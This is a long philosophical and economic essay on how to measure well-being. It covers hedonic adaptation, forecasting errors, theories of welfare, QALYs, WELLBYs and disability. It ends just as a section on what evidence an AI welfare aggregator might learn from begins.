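Another of Crisp's thought experiments is about how much duration should count. You are a soul waiting to be born, and you can choose between a fulfilling human life of about eighty years and the life of an oyster. In the best-known version, the human life is that of the composer Joseph Haydn. The oyster has only a faint, steady pleasure, but its life can be as long as you like.

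If Haydn's life averages 5 points above neutral for 80 years, it contains 400 point-years of happiness. An oyster at 0.01 points would pass that total after 40,000 years. Simple hedonism implies that you should choose the oyster's life if it lasts longer than that, but many people say they would choose Haydn's however long the oyster lived.

This is an objection to adding up feelings without limit, but it doesn't support ignoring magnitude. People who choose Haydn usually think that his life contains something the oyster's lacks, such as music or friendship. They don't have to think that a second century of those things would be worth nothing. Our reactions to such numbers are also hard to trust. Most of us can't picture 40,000 years any better than 4 million, so our indifference between them may be another failure to respond to a large number. Crisp doesn't regard the example as decisive,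 since some people accept that a long enough oyster life would be better.

John Stuart Mill's answer was that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, and that we should ask "competent judges" who have experienced both kinds. No one can compare the lives of a composer and an oyster this way, because no one has lived both, but the idea is useful for ordinary cases. A competent judge of two prizes would have won both 100 dollars and 1,000 dollars and would remember what each win did for her. She could compare the prizes, as the forecasters could, but she would also know how both felt, which a typical forecaster or experiencer does not. She might still remember badly, especially if the experiences differed in length.

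### Feelings that people miss

The claim that feelings hardly change with magnitude comes from people's ratings, and people can be wrong about their own feelings. The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that they often fail to notice their feelings, especially stress and anxiety. Jäger (2009), in *Affective Ignorance*, supports him with a study in which people worked for three hours in a simulated office. Those exposed to low-level background noise showed more signs of stress in their bodies and behaviour than those in quiet, but the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they felt worried, relaxed or tense.

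In an earlier study, less experienced office workers did report more stress after a much shorter exposure to noise. Jäger thinks the experienced workers had got used to the strain and stopped noticing it. If so, their emotional state changed with the noise but their ratings did not.

A hedonist might answer that unnoticed stress doesn't feel bad, so it doesn't count. That is fair if the workers really felt nothing. But a person can feel something without recognizing it. In one of Jäger's examples, a man becomes angry in a meeting and realizes it only when his colleagues mention it. Haybron thinks happiness is a person's whole emotional condition, some of which may never reach awareness. On his view, the noise could make the workers less happy even if they felt no different.

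Other studies have found people who seem to hide distress from themselves. They say they are hardly ever anxious and behave almost perfectly. When researchers show them disturbing material, such as film of industrial accidents, they report little or no distress, but their bodies react at least as strongly as other people's.

How much should this reduce an aggregator's trust in ratings? In *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, Skidelsky accepts that people make mistakes about their own happiness but thinks they are probably reliable in general. He also points out that we can call them reliable only if we have another way to tell how happy they are. Kahneman suggested one in a 2018 interview on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*. To find out whether happiness coaching had worked, he would ask the friends of the people who received it, because people who know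 they have been coached can't easily give an honest answer.

The risk is probably greatest for conditions that stay in the background for months, such as noise or a stressful job. Someone who rates her happiness moments after winning a dollar is unlikely to overlook how she feels, so ignorance of one's feelings is a poor explanation for the flat ratings of small prizes. But an aggregator should check reports about a noisy road against people's sleep, health and behaviour.

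### The argument for the forecaster

The opposite argument gives authority to the person who thinks about an event in advance:

1. Someone thinking calmly about a future event attends to all the relevant facts, including its magnitude.
2. An informed judgement about one's own life has authority over what happens to feel good at the time.
3. So an aggregator should follow the forecaster's sensitivity to magnitude.

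The research on attention gives this argument some support, since forecasters had more attention to spare for the odds than winners did. But people who notice the odds can still miss other relevant things. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found in 1998 that students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, although both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. This looks like focalism, since people who imagine moving to California think about the weather and overlook what would stay the same, such as having deadlines.

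The same mistake can exaggerate the effect of size. Suppose a house buyer correctly expects an extra room to make her 2 points happier whenever she notices it. If she imagines noticing it for all 16 of her waking hours, she expects 32 extra point-hours a day, but if she actually notices it for half an hour, she gets 1 point-hour.

In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen concludes from forecasting research that people greatly overestimate how much major life events affect their happiness. He thinks having a child, for example, makes little difference to most people's average happiness in the long run. His conclusion may be too strong, because the wording of the questions contributed a lot to some of these errors. But forecasters are most accurate about momentary intensity, and that accuracy would not be enough to give them authority over a whole life.

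### Experiences nobody can imagine

It may be impossible to forecast what some experiences will be like, however calmly one thinks. L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You can't know beforehand what being a vampire is like. Becoming one would also change what you care about, so you don't know what sort of person would be living the life you are choosing. Paul calls an experience with both features transformative, and thinks having a child, emigrating or joining the military can be like this.

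This is a problem for the forecaster's argument because reflection can't supply the missing fact. Paul says in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) that we cannot look within ourselves to predict how we will respond. She thinks friends who tell us what parenthood was like for them can't tell us what it will be like for us.

Her critics think she asks for too much. According to *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees. Someone who has brought up a younger brother presumably knows more about what parenthood is like than someone who has never held a baby. Kauppinen argues that what makes an experience good in itself is roughly how pleasant it is, or how much it contributes to happiness. We could then estimate its value without knowing exactly what it is like, just as we can learn that most people enjoy a dish we have never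 tasted.

An aggregator faces a smaller gap in knowledge than a person making her own choice. A ministry that wants to know how parental leave affects 10,000 families can use averages from earlier parents, without having to predict which parents will be delighted and which will be miserable.

The change in what people care about is harder to deal with, because more accurate ratings won't settle which standards the aggregator should use. In Paul's story, everyone who has become a vampire recommends it. Their ratings may be excellent evidence of how vampires feel, but a human who finds drinking blood repulsive could reasonably ask why a vampire's standards should determine whether becoming one is good for her. If the aggregator uses her present standards instead, it may prevent a change she would later be very glad of.

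Kauppinen would avoid some of this by giving feelings less weight in large decisions. He thinks achievement, relationships and meaning usually matter more, and that people should choose what makes sense as the next part of their life story. A couple might have a child because it is the next stage of their relationship, without first predicting how happy they will be. If he is right, people can value an option correctly even when they mispredict how it will feel.

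### A prize, a pain and a disability

The forecaster's argument also relied on the authority of informed judgement, which desire-based theories of well-being support best. According to an actual desire theory, people are better off when they get what they now want. Many economists find this theory convenient because choices are easier to observe than feelings. It also explains why the experience machine seems bad, since someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by imagining she has written one.

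However, people can want things that are plainly bad for them. Crisp describes an angry boy who wants to shoot himself because his mother won't let him go to a nightclub. Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime can also count a life as better when it isn't. Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning. Anyone who took it would satisfy thousands of extra desires without having a better life.

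An informed desire theory counts what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. With that knowledge, the boy would presumably put down the gun. The relevant facts include how the outcome will feel, so an informed forecaster would already know what the experiencers report. The forecasters in the experiments didn't know that winners at long odds would be no happier than winners at short ones, so the theory doesn't give their forecasts authority.

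According to life-satisfaction views, people's well-being depends only on how favourably they judge their lives as a whole. Social scientists often measure life satisfaction without claiming that nothing else matters. Objective-list theories count some things, such as knowledge and friendship, as good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The table shows what each theory implies for three cases.

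| Theory | Winning 1,000 dollars instead of 100 | Twenty minutes of equally strong pain instead of ten | A lasting disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Better by the extra happiness, including any that the money brings later | Twice as bad | Bad if it makes the person's days less pleasant |
| Life-satisfaction views | Better if it leaves her more satisfied with her life | Worse only if it leaves her less satisfied with her life | Bad if it makes her less satisfied with her life |
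| Actual desire theories | Better by as much as she wants the larger prize | Worse for as long as she wants the pain to stop | Bad if it prevents what she wants, though her wants may change |
| Informed desire theories | Better if she would still want it after learning how winners feel and what the money could do | Worse if she would want the shorter pain after learning about both | Bad if it prevents what she would want after learning about life with and without it |
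| Objective-list theories | Better if it brings something on the list, such as time with friends | Worse if freedom from pain is on the list | Bad if it takes away something on the list |

The winner's rating just after the draw doesn't settle how much better the larger prize is on any of these theories. Even a hedonist has to consider how the winner will feel when the rent is due. The theories also don't support simply copying the forecaster's slope. If she wants the 1,000 dollars only because she expects to be thrilled, learning that she won't be should change what she wants. If she wants it for the rent, an objective-list theorist can agree that it would benefit her without measuring the benefit by the strength of her desire.

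Crisp, following Aristotle, makes a related point about all desire theories. We generally want something because we think it is good, rather than the reverse. A person's valuation would then be evidence about what is good for her, which we should test by asking for her reasons. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all the facts and still wants above all to count blades of grass. Some people think counting grass would be best for her, while others think even an informed desire can be for something worthless.

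Theories of well-being agree much more about the longer pain, with life-satisfaction views the main exception. Suppose a faulty painkiller gives a million people ten extra minutes of toothache at strength 4. Weighted by strength, that adds up to 40 million pain-minutes. But a few minutes of toothache may not change anyone's judgement of their life, in which case the total loss of satisfaction is zero. A life-satisfaction view would then count no harm, so it must be leaving something out.

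Actual desires can also conflict over the same pain. Most students in the cold-water experiment presumably wanted to take their hand out during the last 30 seconds, but later chose to repeat the trial that included them. The aggregator could count what a student wanted at the time or what he chose afterwards. Informed desire theories give it a reason to count instead what he would choose after comparing the two amounts of pain, which would probably be the shorter trial.

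### When people adapt to a loss

The theories disagree more sharply about lasting disability, partly because people change after it begins. Suppose Ines, who rates her days at 7 out of 10, loses the use of her legs. Her ratings drop to 3, then rise steadily back to 7 over two years. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the fading of feelings caused by a lasting change.

Before the accident, Ines would have expected it to leave her at 3 for the remaining 40 years of her life, a loss of 4 × 40 = 160 point-years. If her later ratings are accurate, the real loss of happiness is the area of a triangle, (4 × 2) / 2 = 4 point-years, and a hedonist would take this as the right answer. An aggregator that asked her only once, five years after the accident, would record no loss.

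Ines's later 7 is ambiguous. She may really feel as well as before, because she has new interests and rarely thinks about her legs. Or she may have lowered her standard for a good day. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), Haybron describes a patient who becomes more satisfied with his life after a cancer diagnosis because he now cares more about gratitude and courage. He may still believe, without contradiction, that he is worse off than before.

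Haybron thinks satisfaction ratings are partly arbitrary because people can agree about how much they have of what they care about and still disagree about how much is enough. A man might be very satisfied with his life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, without making a mistake either time. A country could report high satisfaction because its people expect very little, and an aggregator that followed these ratings would direct help away from them.

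The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to relying on either happiness or desire. He argued that people who have long been poor or powerless often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what they think they can get. Philosophers call such desires adapted preferences. Crisp's example is a young monk, brought up in a monastery, who turns down work outside as a cook or gardener because he has no idea what it would be like.

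The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that being disabled is not in itself bad for a person, and she objects to treating contentment like Ines's in the same way, as only the result of having given up. People who dismiss disabled people's contentment as mere adaptation have usually already assumed that disability makes life worse, and they use that assumption to reject disabled people's evidence that it doesn't. Adaptation to a loss also can't explain why a person disabled from birth is content, since she has lost nothing.

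Sen and Barnes can both be right about the cases that concern them. A hungry labourer who says he is content is still malnourished, and we can see the harm in his health without assuming anything about his preferences. In Ines's case, we can ask whether she knows her options, whether she would take a cure if one existed, and what she finds difficult. She may say that the worst thing is a station without a lift. Adding one could be worth a great deal to her even though her overall rating has recovered.

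Health economists also face the practical question of whether an aggregator should ask patients or the public to rate such conditions. The theories alone don't justify assuming that the person who adapted is wrong or that the person without the experience is right. Knowing what is best for Ines also wouldn't settle what others may do about it. Crisp notes that someone can believe people are often wrong about their own good and still think it is wrong to interfere with their choices.

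### Kahneman changes his mind

Kahneman spent years developing ways to measure how people feel from moment to moment. But in 2018 he told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, in remarks that Mitrouchev quotes, "I gradually became convinced that people don't want to be happy." By "happy" he meant feeling good here and now. He thought people care much more about being satisfied with their lives as they remember and recount them.

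As an example, Kahneman told Cowen later that year that people greatly enjoy spending time with friends but don't arrange their lives to get as much of it as they could. He concluded that they are not trying to maximize enjoyment. He also gave memory a special place because, as he said on Conversations with Tyler, it is "the only thing we get to keep".

Kahneman said in 2022 that he had not adopted life satisfaction as the best measure of well-being, although some people thought he had, including a friend who recalled the change in a piece for Economics Observatory. He said he had given up on momentary happiness as the full answer because his theory didn't match what people wanted for themselves, and was left puzzled. On the same occasion, the psychologist Paul Dolan told him that he had asked a few hundred students, and 40 percent would rather be happy from day to day than highly satisfied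 with their lives.

Even if nearly everyone preferred satisfaction, that wouldn't show it is better for them unless people's good consists in getting what they want. A hedonist can accept Kahneman's observation and conclude that people often pursue the wrong thing. Dolan points out that research on forecasting gives some reason to think so, because people choose their goals partly by predicting how they will feel.

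Someone who accepts a desire theory needn't treat life satisfaction as the measure of well-being either. A teacher may want her pupils to learn, and be satisfied with her life because she believes they are learning. If she is mistaken, she is still satisfied but doesn't have what she wanted. The experience machine could produce the same satisfaction, so Nozick's objection applies to life-satisfaction views as well as to hedonism.

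Kahneman's statement also gives little support to the forecaster's sensitivity to magnitude. He thought satisfaction depends mostly on comparisons, according to Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy*. If that is right, 1,000 dollars may add a good deal to a woman's satisfaction if her neighbours get nothing but very little if they get the same, even though it pays her rent either way.

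Kahneman's observation is more convincing as a reason to keep a second record. An aggregator that measures only daily mood could miss what people gain from bringing up children or finishing a long project. But he was talking about long-term goals, and he accepted that people prefer pleasant experiences when they think about the short term. Someone with a toothache may care more about the story of her life than about her average mood and still have good reason to want ten minutes of pain instead of twenty.

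## How do welfare economists choose between choices, forecasts and reported experience?

Governments have to decide which drugs to buy and where to build runways, even though philosophers disagree about what well-being is. Most welfare economists advise them by judging welfare from people's choices, but some economists and psychologists would rather use people's reports of their experience. The two sides have argued a lot about health, because healthy people often expect illness to be much worse than patients report it to be.

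### Why economists start with choices

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, says the standard approach rests on three premises: people judge their own well-being better than anyone else can, their judgements come from stable and consistent preferences, and they try to benefit themselves when they choose. An economist who accepts these premises can tell whether a woman called Norma is better off with a salad or a sandwich by finding out which she would choose.

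Bernheim's reasons for deferring to Norma are that it is her life and that only she knows how things feel to her. A government that relies on her choices also doesn't have to pick a theory of well-being, because she can weigh pleasure, health and achievement however she likes.

Economists compare things as different as a park and a bus route by willingness to pay, the most money someone would give up to have each one. They estimate it from surveys, like the one about birds, or from prices, such as the higher rents people pay on quiet streets.

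A wrong forecast can affect both choices and payments. Suppose Nadia can rent either a flat on a noisy road with a fine view or a quiet flat that faces a wall. She expects the view to add 3 point-hours of happiness a day, and quiet to add only 1 because she thinks she would get used to the traffic. A year after moving into the flat with the view, she hardly looks out of the window, so the view adds half a point-hour. The traffic still bothers her, and quiet would have added 2.

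What she was willing to pay depended on her predictions:

willingness to pay = predicted gain from the thing / predicted gain from a dollar spent on something else

If she expected each dollar of monthly spending to add 0.01 point-hours a day, she would have paid 300 dollars a month for the view and 100 for the quiet. Judged by her later experience, they were worth 50 and 200. An economist who concludes from her choice that the view is worth more to her repeats her mistake. If many tenants make it, rents on noisy roads will be too high, and a ministry that uses rents to estimate the harm from a new runway will underestimate it. The enjoyment people expect from each dollar is a forecast too, so those who overestimate how much they would enjoy spending the money elsewhere will offer too little for everything.

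### The case for measuring experience

In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) explain why some economists want to return to Bentham's idea of utility. If whatever people choose counts as best for them, no evidence could show that they choose badly. Choices are also hard to use when preferences change. An addict wants the drug and someone who has recovered does not, so we need something other than their preferences, perhaps reports of happiness, to judge which of them is better off.

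Kahneman proposed experience as a standard for public policy. In the day reconstruction method, which he helped develop, people divide a day into episodes, such as a meeting or the drive home, and record what they did, who was there and how they felt. *QALYs versus Experience* (Kahneman, 2008) describes the U-index, which summarizes these records as the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if its strongest negative feeling was more intense than its strongest positive one.

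American women spent about 18 percent of their time in this state, and the figure for Denmark was about 14 percent. The 10 percent of people who suffered most accounted for nearly 40 percent of all unpleasant time. Abolishing commuting would lower the index by perhaps 1.5 percentage points. Kahneman thought a government that wanted to reduce suffering should probably start with mental illness and chronic pain, from which people get little relief.

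The index compares two feelings that one person reports about one episode, so someone who gives every feeling a high number hardly distorts it. However, a dull meeting and a kidney stone count the same if they last equally long. The index counts minutes and people, but an aggregator would still need a measure of intensity.

### How health economists score an illness

Health economists usually measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Each condition has a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. A person's total is

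QALYs = Σ (weight × years in that condition)

so ten years at a weight of 0.7 come to 7 QALYs, and a cure at the start of those years would add 3.

One way to find a weight is the time trade-off, in which people say how much of their remaining life they would give up to be healthy. Loewenstein and Ubel report asking people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, to imagine they had 120 months to live. The median patient would give up 18 of those months to have normal bowel function again, which implies a weight of 102/120 = 0.85. In a standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. Someone who would accept at most a 10 percent risk gives the condition a weight of 0.9.

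Both methods rely on people's choices, so QALYs measure decision utility. In Britain and many other countries, members of the public make these choices. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire, and researchers convert the answers into a weight using the values the public gave to such descriptions.

Kahneman thinks the public's answers mostly express fear. People asked about blindness can usually see, so they consider how frightened they would be of losing their sight. They also give energy and vitality less weight than these have in people's reports of their own well-being.

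The public pays for the health service and anyone might need it, which is a good reason to let people decide how to share the budget between, say, the young and the old. Defenders of the public's weights can make the same argument for using them, but it is a poor reason to accept people's guesses about how patients feel when we can ask the patients.

### Why the public expects worse than patients report

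Riis and others had dialysis patients and healthy people carry handheld computers for a week and record their mood when prompted at random times. In a separate study, Walsh and Ayton asked about chronic illnesses such as asthma and epilepsy. The Happier Lives Institute reports these averages from the two studies.

| | Dialysis, mood from −2 to 2 | Chronic illness, happiness from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
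| Healthy people, about themselves | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Patients, about themselves | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| Healthy people, about life as a patient | −0.4 | 3.9 |

Healthy people estimated the difference in mood between themselves and dialysis patients at 1.2 points, but the actual difference was 0.1. The patients also overestimated the difference. They thought their mood would be 1.2 if they were healthy, half a point higher than it was, even though most of them had presumably been healthy once.

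Much of the public's error comes from overlooking hedonic adaptation. Kahneman explains adaptation mainly as a change in what people attend to. Just after an accident, a paraplegic woman may think of nothing but her legs. Later she has lunch with friends and argues about politics, and her legs may not affect how she feels during those hours. He reports that within a month of their accidents, paraplegics are in a reasonably good mood more than half the time.

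A forecaster easily misses this because she can't imagine a condition without thinking about it. Kahneman and Schkade call the result the focusing illusion, a form of focalism in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever they have in mind. In a study by Xu and Schwarz, the pleasure drivers said they got from their cars had a correlation of .35 with the cars' value, but their enjoyment of that morning's commute had no correlation with it. People enjoy having an expensive car when they think about it, and on the way to work they mostly think about other things. Similarly, someone who imagines having a colostomy pictures a patient who is thinking about her colostomy.

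These explanations overlap, so it is difficult to say how much of the gap each one accounts for. If patients adapt by turning their attention to other things, a forecaster who pictures them dwelling on their illness makes a single mistake that fits both explanations. Ignorance may also account for some of the gap. People who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics were in a good mood 32 percent of the time, while friends and relatives of paraplegics guessed 53 percent.

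Changed standards, the other possibility in Ines's case, seem to explain less. To test for them, Loewenstein and Ubel asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. The patients used the scale the same way as everyone else. They also ranked their own illness as less severe relative to the other items, which a general shift in standards can't explain.

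Patients don't seem to be pretending to be happier than they are, either. In another study, people with Parkinson's disease reported the same life satisfaction whether the caller said he was from their clinic or from a university survey that didn't mention their illness. But standards do shift in some cases. Older people, for example, mean something different by "perfect health" than young people do.

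### Following people for years

Comparing patients with healthy people shows little about how any one person's feelings change. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, used yearly surveys that followed the same Germans and Britons before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), in *Does happiness adapt?*, found more recovery. They estimated that people regained 30 to 50 percent of the life satisfaction they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was.

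These results look very different from the dialysis patients' near-normal moods, but both the conditions and the questions differ. Kahneman and his colleagues came to believe that mood adapts to new circumstances sooner than life satisfaction does. If so, a man could enjoy most of his day as much as he used to and still say, when prompted to consider his life as a whole, that it has got worse. An aggregator would then record a lasting loss if it used life satisfaction, but almost none if it used mood.

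People adapt much less to some conditions. Kahneman names chronic pain, depression and loud noise, all of which keep drawing attention. Happier Lives Institute cites research in which people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. The public does not seem to expect this, since people in another study the institute cites wrongly predicted that others would adapt better to depression than to paraplegia.

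The institute also cites a finding that symptoms of depression and anxiety are associated with much lower happiness than extreme pain is. This comparison overstates the difference a little. Unhappiness is a symptom of depression, so questions about depression and happiness partly measure the same thing.

### How the choice of rater can reverse a decision

Suppose a health service can afford either to reverse 100 people's colostomies or to treat 100 people with chronic pain. Each patient would benefit for 20 years. If we assume that the pain treatment raises a patient's quality-of-life weight by 0.2, it would produce 100 × 20 × 0.2 = 400 QALYs.

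Current colostomy patients' real answers to trade-off questions imply a loss of 0.15 a year. Kahneman reports that the loss was twice as large, about 0.30, among former patients whose colostomies had been reversed. Current patients' mood was about the same as healthy people's.

| Who rates the colostomy | Loss per year | Gain from 100 reversals | Programme to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former patients, by time trade-off | 0.30 | 600 QALYs | Reversals |
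| Current patients, by time trade-off | 0.15 | 300 QALYs | Pain treatment |
| Current patients, by mood | About 0 | About 0 | Pain treatment |

Every row has the same operation, number of patients and number of years. If the public also underestimates how bad chronic pain is, its ratings would favour the reversals even more.

Former patients have lived both with a colostomy and without one. They remember having it as a dreadful time, while current patients' moods are close to normal. Kahneman takes this as a sign that people judge a condition by comparing it with the one they are in now. The memories may also be partly accurate. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study in which people with a reversible opening of this kind were less satisfied with their lives than people with a permanent one, perhaps because they had no reason to come to terms with it. If so, some former patients really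 did have a worse time than people with permanent openings.

The current patients feel about as well as healthy people, yet half of them would give up at least 18 months out of ten years of life to be rid of the colostomy. Kahneman would suspect the focusing illusion, because the question makes patients think about the colostomy, which they otherwise mostly forget.

Loewenstein and Ubel have some evidence against this. After people thought about good and bad events in their own past and how their feelings had faded, they expected a better quality of life with paraplegia or an amputation. But in a later experiment on four conditions, the same exercise had no significant effect on how much time people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid the condition. People seem to want more from their health than a good mood. The experiment doesn't quite rule out the focusing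 illusion, though, because people who know they would adapt are still thinking about the condition when they answer.

### What reports of happiness leave out

Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither people's choices nor their reported experience is enough on its own. A government that looked only at mood might see little reason to prevent spinal injuries. They think people reasonably care about whether their lives have meaning and about being able to do things, even things they never get round to doing. Mood surveys can also miss grief. A parent whose child died years ago may have a normal average mood and still have moments of terrible pain, which a few random questions a day will probably miss. Asking more often would catch those moments, but it wouldn't measure meaning or opportunity.

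For their most surprising evidence, they had people read about patients who spent their last month in intensive care, and say how much earlier a patient could die and still have had as good a life overall if that month went better. The improvements were less pain, more control over daily surroundings, a say in treatment, and support for the family. The median answer for all four together was 8.3 months.

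This is hard to reproduce by adding up feelings. If healthy life feels like 5 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the improvements raise the last month from −10 to 5, they add 15 point-months, while 8.3 months of healthy life contain 41.5. Loewenstein and Ubel think a good death matters to people beyond how it feels. But the median for a single improvement was between 7.2 and 7.7 months, so the other three seem to have added about a month at most. People who would give up any time at all were more sensitive to the number of improvements, with medians of about 10 or 11 months for one and 24 for all four. The answers show that many people care how their lives end, but an aggregator should be wary of using them to decide how much a better ending is worth.

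Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, argues that economists should keep measuring welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied. He accepts that information about happiness is sometimes useful, but thinks happiness can't replace preferences because the idea is too ambiguous and the objections to equating it with welfare are too serious. He also criticizes Kahneman's earlier view that welfare is a sum of momentary pleasures. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has likewise warned against treating happiness surveys as a direct measure of well-being.

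People sometimes choose what they expect will make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues gave people pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed only six. People usually gave the same answer to both questions. When they didn't, their expectations about things like sense of purpose, control over their lives, status and their family's happiness helped to explain the choice.

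These choices were hypothetical, but they matter for deciding what counts as an error. Someone who takes the better-paid job while expecting to be less happy in it hasn't mispredicted her happiness, so an aggregator that replaced her choice with her happiness rating wouldn't be correcting an error.

### When should an economist overrule a choice?

Bernheim would keep choice as the standard but ignore choices that rest on a misunderstanding. He separates direct judgements, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about how to get them. In one example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She chooses a yellow box over a red one because she remembers bananas in it, but the yellow box contains pears and the red one contains apples. Her direct judgement about fruit is fine, but an economist should give no weight to her indirect judgement about the boxes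 because it is wrong.

Forecasts of feeling fit this scheme easily. If Nadia wanted the view only for the happiness it would bring, choosing the flat was like choosing the yellow box. An economist who respects choices can therefore agree with Kahneman that her choice is poor evidence of her welfare. If she wanted the view because she thinks people should live with something beautiful in front of them, an economist who disagrees has a different opinion about how to live, and Bernheim thinks nothing in economic research justifies overruling hers.

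Economists can identify some mistaken choices without data on happiness. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a choice between two operations for colon cancer, each of which cures 80 percent of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20 percent die. With the second, 16 percent die and 4 percent survive with one of four complications, such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. More than 90 percent of people said they preferred each of these complications to death, which makes the second operation better by nearly everyone's own standards, yet most people chose the first.

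Even well-informed choices can conflict. Bernheim doubts that people have a complete set of preferences in advance. He thinks they weigh up what matters only when they have to decide something, so their choices may depend on the circumstances. He therefore ranks one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. If the price someone would accept for an object varies from 3 to 5 dollars depending on how she is asked, the economist concludes only that its value to her is somewhere in that range.

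We could apply the same idea to the colostomies by treating current and former patients' answers as one person's choices at two times. If neither answer is a mistake, 100 reversals are worth between 300 and 600 QALYs. The pain treatment produces 400 QALYs, which is within that range, so choices alone wouldn't settle which programme to fund. They would if the treatment produced 250 or 700 QALYs. Reporting the range is more honest than using one group's answer and hiding the disagreement, but the health service still has to choose a programme.

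One of Bernheim's two main objections to making reported well-being the standard instead is that people may leave out things they care about when they answer. At a party, Norma says wine would make her happier than soda, but she chooses soda because she has to drive home. Her answer is true, but giving her wine because of it would be bad for her. An aggregator could avoid this mistake by counting the rest of the evening, including the risk of a crash, but only if it had the information that she was driving.

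He also correctly points out that asking people how they feel at each moment doesn't show how to combine the moments. It doesn't have to, because the axioms in *Back to Bentham?* already provide a method.

### Well-being-adjusted life years

Some governments and charities now put reported well-being directly into their calculations. A well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is usually a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. A programme that raises 200 people's satisfaction by half a point for three years produces 200 × 0.5 × 3 = 300 WELLBYs. Unlike QALYs, WELLBYs can measure the benefits of things outside health care, such as a youth club or a quieter street.

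The UK Treasury's 2021 *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal*, written for officials who compare the costs and benefits of policies, recommends valuing a WELLBY at 13,000 pounds in 2019 prices, with a range from 10,000 to 16,000. The 10,000 figure comes from dividing the value of a QALY, about 70,000 pounds, by seven, on the assumption that a year in full health is worth seven more points of life satisfaction than a year in a state as bad as death. The points come from people's reports about their own lives, but their money value still depends partly on what people say they would pay or give up.

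The Happier Lives Institute also prefers reported experience to forecasts. It argues that QALYs are less valid because they rely on people's intuitions about illnesses they don't have. Donors can misjudge other people's needs in a similar way. In one study it cites, donors expected homeless people to rate their physical needs at 8.84 out of 10 and psychological needs such as meaning at 6.81. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5.

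The institute recommends asking people about their lives in general, because questions about a particular problem make it seem larger than it is. It also recommends asking several times over a long period and avoiding questions about the past. Smith and others found one reason to avoid such questions when they studied people who had received a kidney transplant. Before the operation, the patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100, but a year later it had risen by 15. They also remembered their quality of life before the operation as much lower than they had said at the time. A charity that asked them only afterwards would have overestimated how much the operation helped.

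These recommendations would correct much bad forecasting. But they don't answer Loewenstein and Ubel's objection, because a colostomy patient's report about her life in general may still leave out something she would give up 18 months of life to have. The institute says direct reports are essential "if wellbeing is ultimately what matters", but the dispute is partly about what wellbeing includes.

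### Informing people without deciding for them

The main moral objection to overriding people's forecasts is that it would be paternalistic, interfering with their choices for their own good. A man may be entitled to accept a dangerous operation to avoid a colostomy, even if patients who have one are usually cheerful. A researcher can learn little about what that man wants from his life by measuring the average patient's mood.

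Loewenstein and Ubel reply that we can correct a patient's forecast without making the choice for him. A leaflet or video could explain how people with each condition feel from day to day, and the patient could use that information however he liked. He may still want the operation. In Loewenstein and Ubel's experiments, many people still wanted to avoid conditions after learning how well they would adapt to them.

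Informing people is hard. The order in which patients read about a treatment's risks and benefits affects their choices, and one has to come first. Stories from other patients hold people's attention but can make them ignore the statistics. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, nobody has found a way to make healthy people appreciate what living with a colostomy is like for someone who has got used to it.

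The reply is also weaker when one budget serves everyone. If a health service stops paying for reversals because patients' moods are normal, a patient who can't afford the operation can't choose it, however well informed she is. Using the public's uncorrected forecasts wouldn't avoid this problem, because people with chronic pain might then go without treatment.

For such decisions, Loewenstein and Ubel suggest having a random group of citizens hear the evidence about patients' experience, discuss it at length and propose a policy. The group could learn that colostomy patients feel about as well as other people but would still give up 15 percent of their remaining lives for a cure, and then decide how much each fact should count. Kahneman was less hopeful that people answering surveys could make such trade-offs. He thought no single number is the utility of a health state, and wanted researchers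 to report several measures and leave the decision to policy makers.

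## What would an AI aggregator learn from, and how would each rule behave?

AI developers often train a system to raise a single score, rather than keeping several measures separate as Kahneman recommended for health. If they want the score to represent people's welfare, they have to choose what evidence to base it on, and that choice largely determines how sensitive the system will be to size, duration and numbers.

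An AI aggregator could learn from four kinds of evidence. People rate a chatbot's answer before they know what will come of it. They react while using a product, for instance by staying or leaving. Some report later how things turned out. People have also written a great deal about their feelings, and developers train language models on that writing.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

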